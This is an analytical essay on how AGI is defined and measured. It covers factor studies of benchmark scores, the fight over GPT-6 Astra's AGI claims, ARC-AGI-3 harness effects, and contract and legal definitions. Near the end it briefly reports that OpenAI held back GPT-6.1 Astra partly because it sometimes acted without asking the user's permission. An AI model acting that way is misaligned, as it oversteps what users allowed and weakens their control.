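Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. They analysed the models' scores on 12 tests of mathematics, common sense, reading and specialist knowledge. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. One general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores, more than g usually does in people.

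Test length explains part of the difference from people. Half of the AI tests had 300 questions or more, and long tests give more consistent scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than for people.

Gignac had earlier proposed that "AGI" should mean this pattern of correlations, because psychologists find general intelligence in people at every level of ability. But correlations describe a group of systems, so under this proposal nobody could call a single system an AGI, and a group of very weak systems could have the pattern. In the study, Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability". They leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning skills the models picked up from their training data.

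Later studies found a general factor in newer models and on other tests. Kearns (2026) analysed 19 tasks, including spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers ten widely used tests. Krakauer followed major models released between 2019 and 2025, though few of them had been given the same tests. Zhu (2026) used leaderboard scores from July 2026 in *One Capability or Many*, including scores on four tests meant to resemble paid work.

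| Study | Systems | Tests | Variation explained by the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of the variation that the tests share) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Zhu's 96 systems include some models more than once, at different settings. The number of smaller factors beneath the general one is much less certain. Zhu cites a study of 29 models that found three factors and another of 60 models that found eight, and points out that the number depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors to keep.

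Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of tests rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. A mathematics test therefore predicts the ranking on a coding test nearly as well as on another mathematics test. This agreement led the group to combine 39 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which puts the capability of every model and the difficulty of every test on one scale, so the index can compare models that never took the same test.

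Agreement about the order of models does not show how far apart they are. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which each point means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. If Lewis is right, the index can show that one model is better than another, but not that progress was twice as fast this year as last.

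### What else could produce the factor

The simplest explanation for why abilities go together is that newer models are better at everything. In the same way, reading and arithmetic correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15, mostly because the older children are better at both. Epoch AI gives the example of a test with results for models ranging from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

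To remove this effect, researchers can predict each score from the model's release date and analyse only what is left over. Krakauer's general component then explains 77 per cent of the variation instead of 90 per cent. Zhu's general factor falls from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent of the variation that the tests share, though the sample is too small to be sure that it fell at all. A single general factor remains in both studies. Zhu warns that the correction also removes some real progress, because newer models have better data and training methods.

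Model size may also explain the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network. Kearns argues that the general factor is little more than a stand-in for size. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between the 19 tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. In a statistical model that included size, the single dominant factor was replaced by two, which accounted for 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variation.

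However, this statistical model also rescaled the scores. When Kearns rescaled them and left size out, the split was almost the same, at 41 and 37 per cent, so the rescaling rather than size seems to have split the dominant factor. Even a link with size would not make general ability less real, just as strength is no less real because bigger muscles produce it.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the more than 4,000 entries on the leaderboard it studied are modified copies of a few original models, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Copies can't fully explain the correlations between scores, because Ilić and Gignac got very similar results whether they kept 2,415 models, 1,599 or 591. *AI Cartography* also compares six possible structures for the scores. The one that best combined a close fit to the correlations with accurate prediction of withheld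 answers had a general factor plus a separate factor for each test.

The tests may also be too alike. Ilić and Gignac's three measures of specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they hardly count as three tests, and none of their tests measured spatial ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes its own 75 per cent partly to a fault in current testing, because many popular tests measure the same thing. Ilić and Gignac answer that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. But when Epoch AI analysed a more varied set of tests, including video games, operating a computer and understanding video, the general component explained only about half of the variation.

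The share can be lower still within a single test. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that one component explains 50.5 per cent of the variation between the questions of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, but only 16.5 per cent for BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because answers to single questions are noisier than whole test scores. But the gap between the two tests shows that "coding ability" may be close to a single ability on one test and many abilities on another.

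### One ability, or work on everything at once

None of these corrections removes the general factor or explains it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that could produce it. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but every score rises because customers want all of the abilities and developers work on them all. Test scores look much the same in both worlds. Psychologists face the same problem with people, because a single capacity and many cooperating abilities can produce identical correlations between test scores.

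Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. After the general component, the next largest separated models good at operating computers and doing office tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the office-work end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the group named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its models had not also become exceptional at mathematics. The component was only borderline statistically significant. The weakness in mathematics also seems not to have lasted, since Claude Opus 5.5 later equalled GPT-6 Astra on Chandra and colleagues' physics calculations when neither could use the web. That change fits either world, because Anthropic may have worked on mathematics specifically or improved its models in general.

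Krakauer goes further and argues that models now gain some skills at the expense of others. After removing the general component from the scores on five tests, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative. Most of this result follows arithmetically from removing that component. The five tests count almost equally in it, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average score, which leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero. A model that scores above its own average on some tests must then score below it on others, however good it is at all of them. With five tests, this alone makes the average remaining correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer reports −0.24.

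The change over time is better evidence of specialisation. The general component explained 92 per cent of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 per cent among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to laboratories beginning to build models in different ways. Samples of seven are too small to establish a trend, and Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still has a dominant factor.

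Zhu also tried prediction, which is a harder test of an overall score than summarising known results. Zhu withheld each of the four tests of paid work in turn and predicted the models' results from the other eleven tests. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the differences between models, and three separate factors accounted for 81 per cent. The average did better than the three factors under another family of statistical methods, but those methods predicted less well overall. An average is therefore a good summary, but it probably misses something. The eleven tests also usually included some similar to the withheld one, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks unlike any existing test.

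Epoch AI suggests finding a test of something unusual that no developer has trained for, and checking whether the scores follow the general component. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. The answer matters for AGI because in the deep world, a high overall score is a reason to expect success at a task that nobody has prepared the system for, while in the contingent world, it mainly reflects what developers have already worked on.

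### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that AI systems will not fit on any single scale of intelligence. They call an intelligence "strange" if its strengths and weaknesses do not follow the usual human pattern. Such an intelligence may be superhuman in one field and subhuman in another, and even within one field it may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant" systems that far exceed people in some areas and fall far below them in others.

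Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do and accept that it comes in degrees, but they think any formula for measuring it has equally plausible alternatives that give very different results. For example, picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex visual processing, but it is unclear why human vision should belong to the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. Yet leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human thinking and much of what AI researchers have worked on.

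They conclude that a foolish mistake does not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, because even the most capable strange intelligence will fail at some tasks that look easy. They also conclude that an excellent result on one kind of task does not justify assuming broad ability. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but those tests have been evidence of wider ability only in humans.

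This seems to conflict with the factor studies, in which success on one test predicts success on others. A made-up example shows how both can be true.

| | Physics calculations | Games without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Older AI system | 60 | 1 |
| Newer AI system | 75 | 2 |
| Newest AI system | 90 | 3 |
| Person | 10 | 100 |

Among the three AI systems, physics and game scores correlate perfectly, so a single factor explains all the variation. But all three play the games very badly by human standards, and adding the person to the sample changes the correlation from 1 to −0.93. Factor studies compare AI systems with one another, while claiming that a system has reached human level requires comparing it with people. Even a perfect general factor among AI systems would therefore be no evidence that their abilities are balanced as human abilities are.

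Real profiles can be nearly as uneven. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's visual puzzles, consists of small games that players must work out without instructions. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reports that when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 all scored under 1 per cent, while people scored 100 per cent. Their successors, now several versions later, are still uneven. They excel at research calculations in physics but, as Kelly and colleagues found, still make mistakes about pictures that people find easy.

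ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as a test of the demands that real-world tasks make on AI agents: novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, performance in the games should not be used to infer performance on real-world tasks, since a system may fail to plan in an unfamiliar game and still plan well when writing software. The first ARC-AGI-3 results also could not serve as the unusual test that Epoch AI is looking for, because every model scored below 1 per cent, which leaves hardly any differences between models to correlate with other scores.

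Chilson and Schwitzgebel are less convincing when they doubt that general intelligence exists even in people. They rely on Howard Gardner's theory of separate intelligences, which does not fit well with the correlations between people's scores on different tests. Their case against a single scale also still allows some comparisons. They agree that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". A system that beats another at every task on a list also ranks higher under any formula that rewards better scores. Their argument rules out only a precise ranking of systems with very different strengths.

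### The comparison with physical strength

A concept can be useful without supporting precise rankings. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares intelligence with physical strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and gripping. People don't list these claims separately because they are almost always true or false together. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since one might be better at boxing and the other at lifting. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no fact about whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

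On this view a concept is a bundle of useful correlations and needs no single mechanism behind it. Alexander says people could fairly drop the word "strength" if arm strength turned out to have nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win fights. For intelligence, he points out that scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72, almost as high as the 0.76 correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands. The comparison is a little generous, because gripping is the same task with either hand. Arm and leg strength would be a fairer match for verbal and mathematical ability, but Alexander gives no figure for them.

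The post is a good answer to the view that intelligence must be either a single substance or a meaningless term. The factor studies suggest that the concept is also useful for comparing language models, since "GPT-4 is more capable than GPT-2" summarizes many specific claims, nearly all of which are true.

By Alexander's own condition, "strength" is a poor word for comparing people with machines, though it is useful for comparing people. Among people, lifting is a good guide to gripping because the same body, hormones and health affect both. This doesn't hold for a forklift, which can lift far more than Tyson but cannot box, wrestle or open a jar. Asking whether it is stronger than Tyson overall is pointless, so people just say how much it can lift. An AI system that is superhuman at physics and weak at reading pictures is more like the forklift than like Schwarzenegger.

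Alexander would reply that neural networks are not like forklifts. He sees the brain as a large network that can learn almost anything, and thinks larger networks with more training data do better at all kinds of tasks, whether in frogs, people or computers. The "bitter lesson" of his title, a phrase from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that adding computing power and data has worked better than building in expert knowledge of language or vision. Network size and training data would then be a shared cause of correlated abilities in animals and AI systems, as muscle is for different kinds of strength. The history of AI supports his account of what improves these systems, but a shared cause of improvement does not guarantee the same profile of abilities. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a model's size accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in general ability, with diminishing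 returns.

One of Alexander's own explanations of strength also fits the contingent world. Some people are strong all over because they are bodybuilders who exercise every muscle. Their arm and leg strength correlate, and calling them strong is useful, but exercising one muscle did not strengthen the others. If AI developers likewise train each ability separately, "intelligent" is still a convenient word for their systems, but it gives less reason to expect the systems to be good at tasks they weren't trained on.

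### Scoring machines on a map of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities instead of looking for whatever structure machines have. Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the model, co-wrote the definition. It gives a system up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

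| Ability | Example of what it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a short list of digits | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story later | 0 | 0 |
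| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so there is no official score for anything as recent as GPT-6. The definition describes tasks that anyone can try on a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, rather than a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for developers to train their systems to score well, but it also leaves more to the scorer's judgement.

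Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth. Other weights would change the totals a good deal. If knowledge, reading and mathematics each counted double and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74. But the weights cannot change which systems qualify as AGI, because a system needs full marks on every ability to reach 100. The dispute over weights therefore affects only scores below 100, which measure by convention how far a system is from AGI.

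Hendrycks and colleagues use human intelligence as their model because, they argue, people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They consider Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory the best-supported account of human abilities, since it draws on more than a century of factor analysis. They also value tests that isolate basic abilities, such as simple memory tests, because these expose weaknesses that a system may cover with its strengths on complicated tasks. An average over popular benchmarks would miss gaps like the one between GPT-5's zero for storing new long-term memories and its full marks for mathematics.

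Kearns objects that applying this model of human abilities to machines inevitably distorts it. Unlike people, language models improve predictably as parameters are added, and they have read most of the internet before taking the test. The model's factors come from differences between people, and differences between machines may group in other ways. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four of the model's broad abilities to their 591 language models but got impossible results. Besides the general factor, they found only one smaller factor, which combined knowledge and reading. This is only weak evidence against the model, because their tests of reasoning were poor and psychologists have trouble separating knowledge from reading in people too.

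Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence by whether a machine can do what a well-educated adult can do. A map of human abilities is a reasonable checklist for that purpose, however the machine is organised, just as the same driving test works for a person and a self-driving car. The objection would be decisive against a claim that machines have ten abilities inside them, but the definition doesn't depend on that claim.

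It is difficult to infer a system's abilities from its results on the checklist. Psychologists can measure people's working memory by having them repeat digits for a few minutes, because the result predicts how well they do many other tasks that need working memory. Nobody has shown that the result predicts this in machines, and a developer could train a system to repeat digits without improving anything else. A list drawn from differences between people may also leave out abilities in which people hardly differ. Almost any adult who can solve an arithmetic problem about Anna's apples can solve the same problem about Ben's, so test designers have had no reason to measure that ability. Kearns cites studies in which changing only the names in a problem, or rewording it, sharply altered a language model's score.

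## What happens when the definitions are applied

When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, hardly anyone concluded that machines had general intelligence, although Allen Newell and I. J. Good had expected a strong chess program to come close to it. Researchers have since proposed many other tests of AGI. Machines have passed some, but each time people have continued to dispute whether machines have general intelligence, sometimes for good reasons.

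### Tests proposed as marks of AGI

Of the four tests MIRI listed in 2013, the one that looked easiest was a strict form of Turing's test, for which the businessman Hugh Loebner offered $100,000. A program had to convince half the judges that it was human during a 30-minute conversation in which it also interpreted sounds and pictures. Nobody won the money before the competition ended. In 2025, judges usually took GPT-4.5 for a person, but in an easier version with five-minute, text-only conversations. Whether machines have passed Turing's test therefore depends on the version, though the newest models might well pass Loebner's version too.

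The coffee test comes from Steve Wozniak's 2007 prediction that nobody would ever build a robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar house. In January 2024 the company Figure showed a robot that had learned to put a pod into a coffee machine and start it. The full test also requires the robot to find the machine and the coffee, and no robot is generally accepted as having passed it.

Goertzel's student test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. Language models do well in many university exams, but a degree also takes years of laboratory work and group projects, in which students build on what they learned earlier.

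MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser preferred the employment test, which comes from Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers. Machines pass if they can do the economically important jobs people do, whether or not they actually replace the workers. Muehlhauser suggested drawing up a list of jobs with a vocational exam for each. He admitted this was a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass all the exams.

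GDPval, a test OpenAI published in 2025, measures something similar. According to an opinion column on the Argentine news site Infobae, AI systems competed with experienced professionals from 44 occupations at particular tasks, and judges compared the results without knowing who had produced them. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 per cent of the comparisons, and a few months later GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9 per cent. But the tasks came with complete instructions, and people at work often have to find out what needs doing.

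The column also reports figures from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete alone by how long an expert would take to do them. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 50% of the time at tasks that take an expert about 12 hours, and 80% of the time at tasks that take about 70 minutes. The 70-minute figure would matter more to an employer who can't check every result.

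| Test | Result by late 2026 | Did people accept it as proof of AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess at champion level | Passed in 1997 | No |
| Turing's test | Passed in short text conversations | A few did |
| Coffee in an unfamiliar house | No generally accepted pass | |
| University degree | Good results in exams, but not in the whole test | |
| Employment | Good results at many tasks, but not in most whole jobs | Disputed |

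### When it is fair to drop a test

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, or demanding something harder whenever a machine meets the old demand. The accusation is only sometimes fair. Newell and Good valued chess as a sign of much wider abilities, but Deep Blue played superbly without them. This showed that chess was a poor test of those abilities, so researchers had good reason to drop it.

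Demanding a new test is harder to justify when a machine has passed the old one and also has the wider abilities the test was supposed to indicate. Turing's test is closer to this case than chess is. The models that pass for people in conversation can also write programs, translate and solve physics problems, so conversation was a much better sign of breadth than chess. Sceptics can still fairly reject the verdict, but they need to name an important ability these models lack, such as learning a job over several months.

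In September 2026 the consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticized Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI companies, for judging a new model by ten tasks from a bet he had made, although he had helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. It said several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. They range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

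Forrester is right that few people could write such books. But Marcus and Brundage published the list at the end of 2024, ten months before the definition appeared, so Marcus did not invent a harder test because a model had passed the easier one. He has endorsed two standards of different difficulty, so when he denies that a system is AGI, his meaning depends on which one he is using.

Supporters of a claim can change the standard too, by lowering it. OpenAI's Charter set a demanding standard in 2018. By 2024, according to Scientific American, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had stopped thinking of AGI as a moment in time, and told an interviewer that the two of them would probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrived. That may be an honest response to how AI developed, but it also makes the claim that AGI has arrived much easier to defend.

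### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

Brockman was less exact in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, he said, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI with chips, posted that "AGI has arrived". Marcus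 replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions.

The AGI Society, which is linked to the main academic conference on AGI, made the same complaint about both men. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed, and notes that none of them is generally accepted. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well AI operates a computer. It scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, two other tests of AI agents.

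The AGI Society had to rely on earlier models for some of the oldest tests. It lists only "prior GPT evidence" for Turing's test and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it. Results from different systems do not necessarily add up to one general system. For example, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, but a more capable internal model found it, and Astra helped put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but weaker evidence of what Astra can do.

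### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's most disputed result came from ARC-AGI-3, the instruction-free games on which leading models had scored under 1 per cent in March. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The games were the same, but the harness, the software connecting the model to them, was different.

On each turn of a game, a model receives a description of the screen, reasons privately and then chooses an action. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and summarises the history when it grows too long.

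In July, OpenAI showed how much the test harness can affect a model's score, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

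Astra's two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. Comparing scores at the same setting makes the effect of memory clearer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did almost perfectly at every setting shown when its reasoning was preserved. When it wasn't, more effort helped a lot, probably because the model had to reconstruct what it had already worked out.

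Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The other harness is closer to how customers use Astra and to how people play, since the human players could remember their thoughts between moves. It is fairer for comparing Astra with people, as long as it is clear that the system being tested includes the software that manages its memory.

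ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. The score also depends on how few actions a player takes, so a typical person would not necessarily get full marks. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. ARC Prize's baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. Astra, at maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than this on 96 per cent of levels.

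That result bears directly on Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. ARC Prize, which uses his approach, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It had expected people to remain more efficient learners than machines, and Astra's result proved it wrong for these games. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had also announced at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard when it refused to call Astra an AGI.

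Outsiders had doubted the ARC-AGI series before any model mastered it. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that some researchers hailed a breakthrough towards AGI when OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI, but that the computer scientist Ben Recht called the test "so specific and weird". His complaint applies less to ARC-AGI-3, which covers exploring, setting goals and planning as well as recognising patterns, though that is still far from "any skill".

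### One model, several verdicts

The definitions give different verdicts on Astra, and some give none.

| Definition of AGI | Verdict on Astra | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not established | Strong results at set tasks, less evidence about whole jobs |
| Hassabis: can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can | Doubtful | AI still makes mistakes about pictures that people find easy |
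| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks for ten abilities | No official score | The published scores cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| ARC Prize: learns any skill as efficiently as people | Not established | Better than the human baseline, but only in one kind of game |
| Chen and colleagues: can do almost all cognitive tasks | Yes | They thought weaker models had already qualified |
| *Levels of AGI* | Arguably "competent", not "superhuman" | Broad professional ability with clear weaknesses |
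| Legg and Hutter: achieves goals in many environments | None | The definition has no threshold |

*Levels of AGI* gives the most informative verdict because it rates systems by level instead of giving a yes or no. To be rated "competent", a system only has to match the median skilled adult at most tasks. GPT-5.2 won or tied most of its comparisons with professionals nine months before Astra appeared, and Astra solved almost all of Chandra and colleagues' physics problems. These results support a rating of "competent", at least for clearly specified work at a computer.

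An evaluator who gave more weight to learning that takes months, or to work that nobody has specified, could reasonably place Astra lower. The word "most" allows some weaknesses but does not specify which tasks count. Astra does not reach the top level, "superhuman", on any reasonable list of tasks, because people still do better at some simple visual ones. Forrester accepts that AGI has arrived but calls it just barely competent.

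### Disagreements about facts and about words

If two people would still disagree about Astra after agreeing on the result of every test, they are disagreeing about what AGI means or about what matters.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told the magazine Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Anyone with access to the model can test this prediction. But such a failure would refute only the claim that Astra matches people at every cognitive task. Someone who defines AGI as matching people at most tasks could accept the failure and still call Astra an AGI.

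Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the magazine that OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra. Employers could run trials to help establish whether Astra can outperform accountants without supervision, but people would still have to decide whether the definition's "most economically valuable work" includes nursing and plumbing. Including them makes the standard much harder for a system without a body to meet.

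The argument about memory is partly about what counts as learning and partly about what systems can do. Stratechery's Ben Thompson asked Brockman whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning after training, or whether writing things down is enough. Brockman considered this a detail. He cared more about whether the system adapts to its user, and was surprised by how far models had got with notes alone. Someone who defines learning by its results can test whether notes are enough by giving a system a job for six months and measuring how much it improves, but someone who requires the network itself to change will not accept that test, however well the system does.

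The writer in Infobae thinks that, apart from superintelligence, people use "AGI" for at least two things: a system that does well-defined tasks under supervision, and one that its owner can trust to work unsupervised. On 28 September OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission. People who use either definition can agree that the model has this fault, but it counts heavily against calling the model AGI in the second sense and hardly at all in the first.

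### The Bay Area and the fuzzy cloud

Disagreements like these mattered less when AI was much weaker. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. People disagree about which towns belong to the Bay Area, but a driver who is still far away can choose the right road without an exact address, and only has to decide between San Francisco and San Jose when closer.

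Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar argument and concludes that it is time to give up the term. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, the term was useful for distinguishing broadly capable machines from programs that could only filter spam or read zip codes, because no existing system was close to meeting any of the definitions. Today's systems meet some definitions but not others. One person may use "AGI" for the model o3 with a few tools, another for AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third for a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included. Toner thinks the term now does harm because all three believe they are discussing the same thing.

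Toner acknowledges that the differences between definitions might not have mattered if AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person. It would then have met the definitions at about the same time. Irving's comparison understates how far apart the definitions could be. A driver who reaches San Jose is only about an hour from San Francisco, but a system with uneven abilities could meet one definition of AGI many years before another.

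She suggests that instead of predicting what will happen "after AGI", people name the change they expect, such as AI that does all AI research by itself, AI that is as adaptable as people, AI that could maintain its own supply of energy and chips, or AI that deserves moral consideration. Some of these replacements are better than others. Self-sufficiency is fairly easy to recognise, because it depends on whether the machines could keep the power stations and chip factories running without human help. "As adaptable as people" still leaves open which people and which tasks.

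Toner recommends the term "superintelligence" to readers who only want to say that AI still has far to go. The term is also fuzzy, but what it describes is still distant enough to indicate a direction. One reader doubted that this would last, because misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing.

Toner makes a persuasive argument about communication. It suggests that the label "AGI" adds little to any of the separate definitions, but it does not show that the definitions are incoherent. The confusion would also shrink if a system outperformed people at every task on everyone's lists.

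### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

People who write contracts and laws must define a term precisely if money or prison depends on it. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology originally excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached it. The definition in OpenAI's Charter gave the board wide discretion over a question worth billions of dollars.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This financial criterion doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but it can give strange results. A fairly narrow system might earn that much from advertising. If competitors gave away something similar, a brilliant system might earn little.

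In October 2025, the companies agreed instead that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A panel can settle a dispute without a theory, as a jury does when it decides whether a driver was careless. Its members would still have had to agree on what they were looking for, and the verdicts on Astra suggest that the choice of experts could have decided the outcome.

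By September 2026, the AGI clause was apparently no longer in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. Thompson told Brockman he thought it was out, and Brockman did not contradict him. If Thompson was right, Brockman could announce the AGI era without affecting what OpenAI and Microsoft owed each other.

### "Super Intelligence" in US government documents

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents and public statements. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, cites the abilities of the newest systems as the reason for the change. But for now it defines "Super Intelligence" the way an existing federal law defines "artificial intelligence", as any machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions,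 recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments.

A spam filter fits this definition because it predicts which messages are unwanted and decides where to put them. Under the order, it is a Super Intelligence, although it exceeds people at almost nothing except speed. The definition doesn't rely on a theory of intelligence or any level of ability. It works as law because it describes in broad terms what a system does, and the new name doesn't change what it covers.

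The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the newer abilities. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the White House does not have to publish the proposal and that only Congress can change the statute. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the old statutory definition for the new term.

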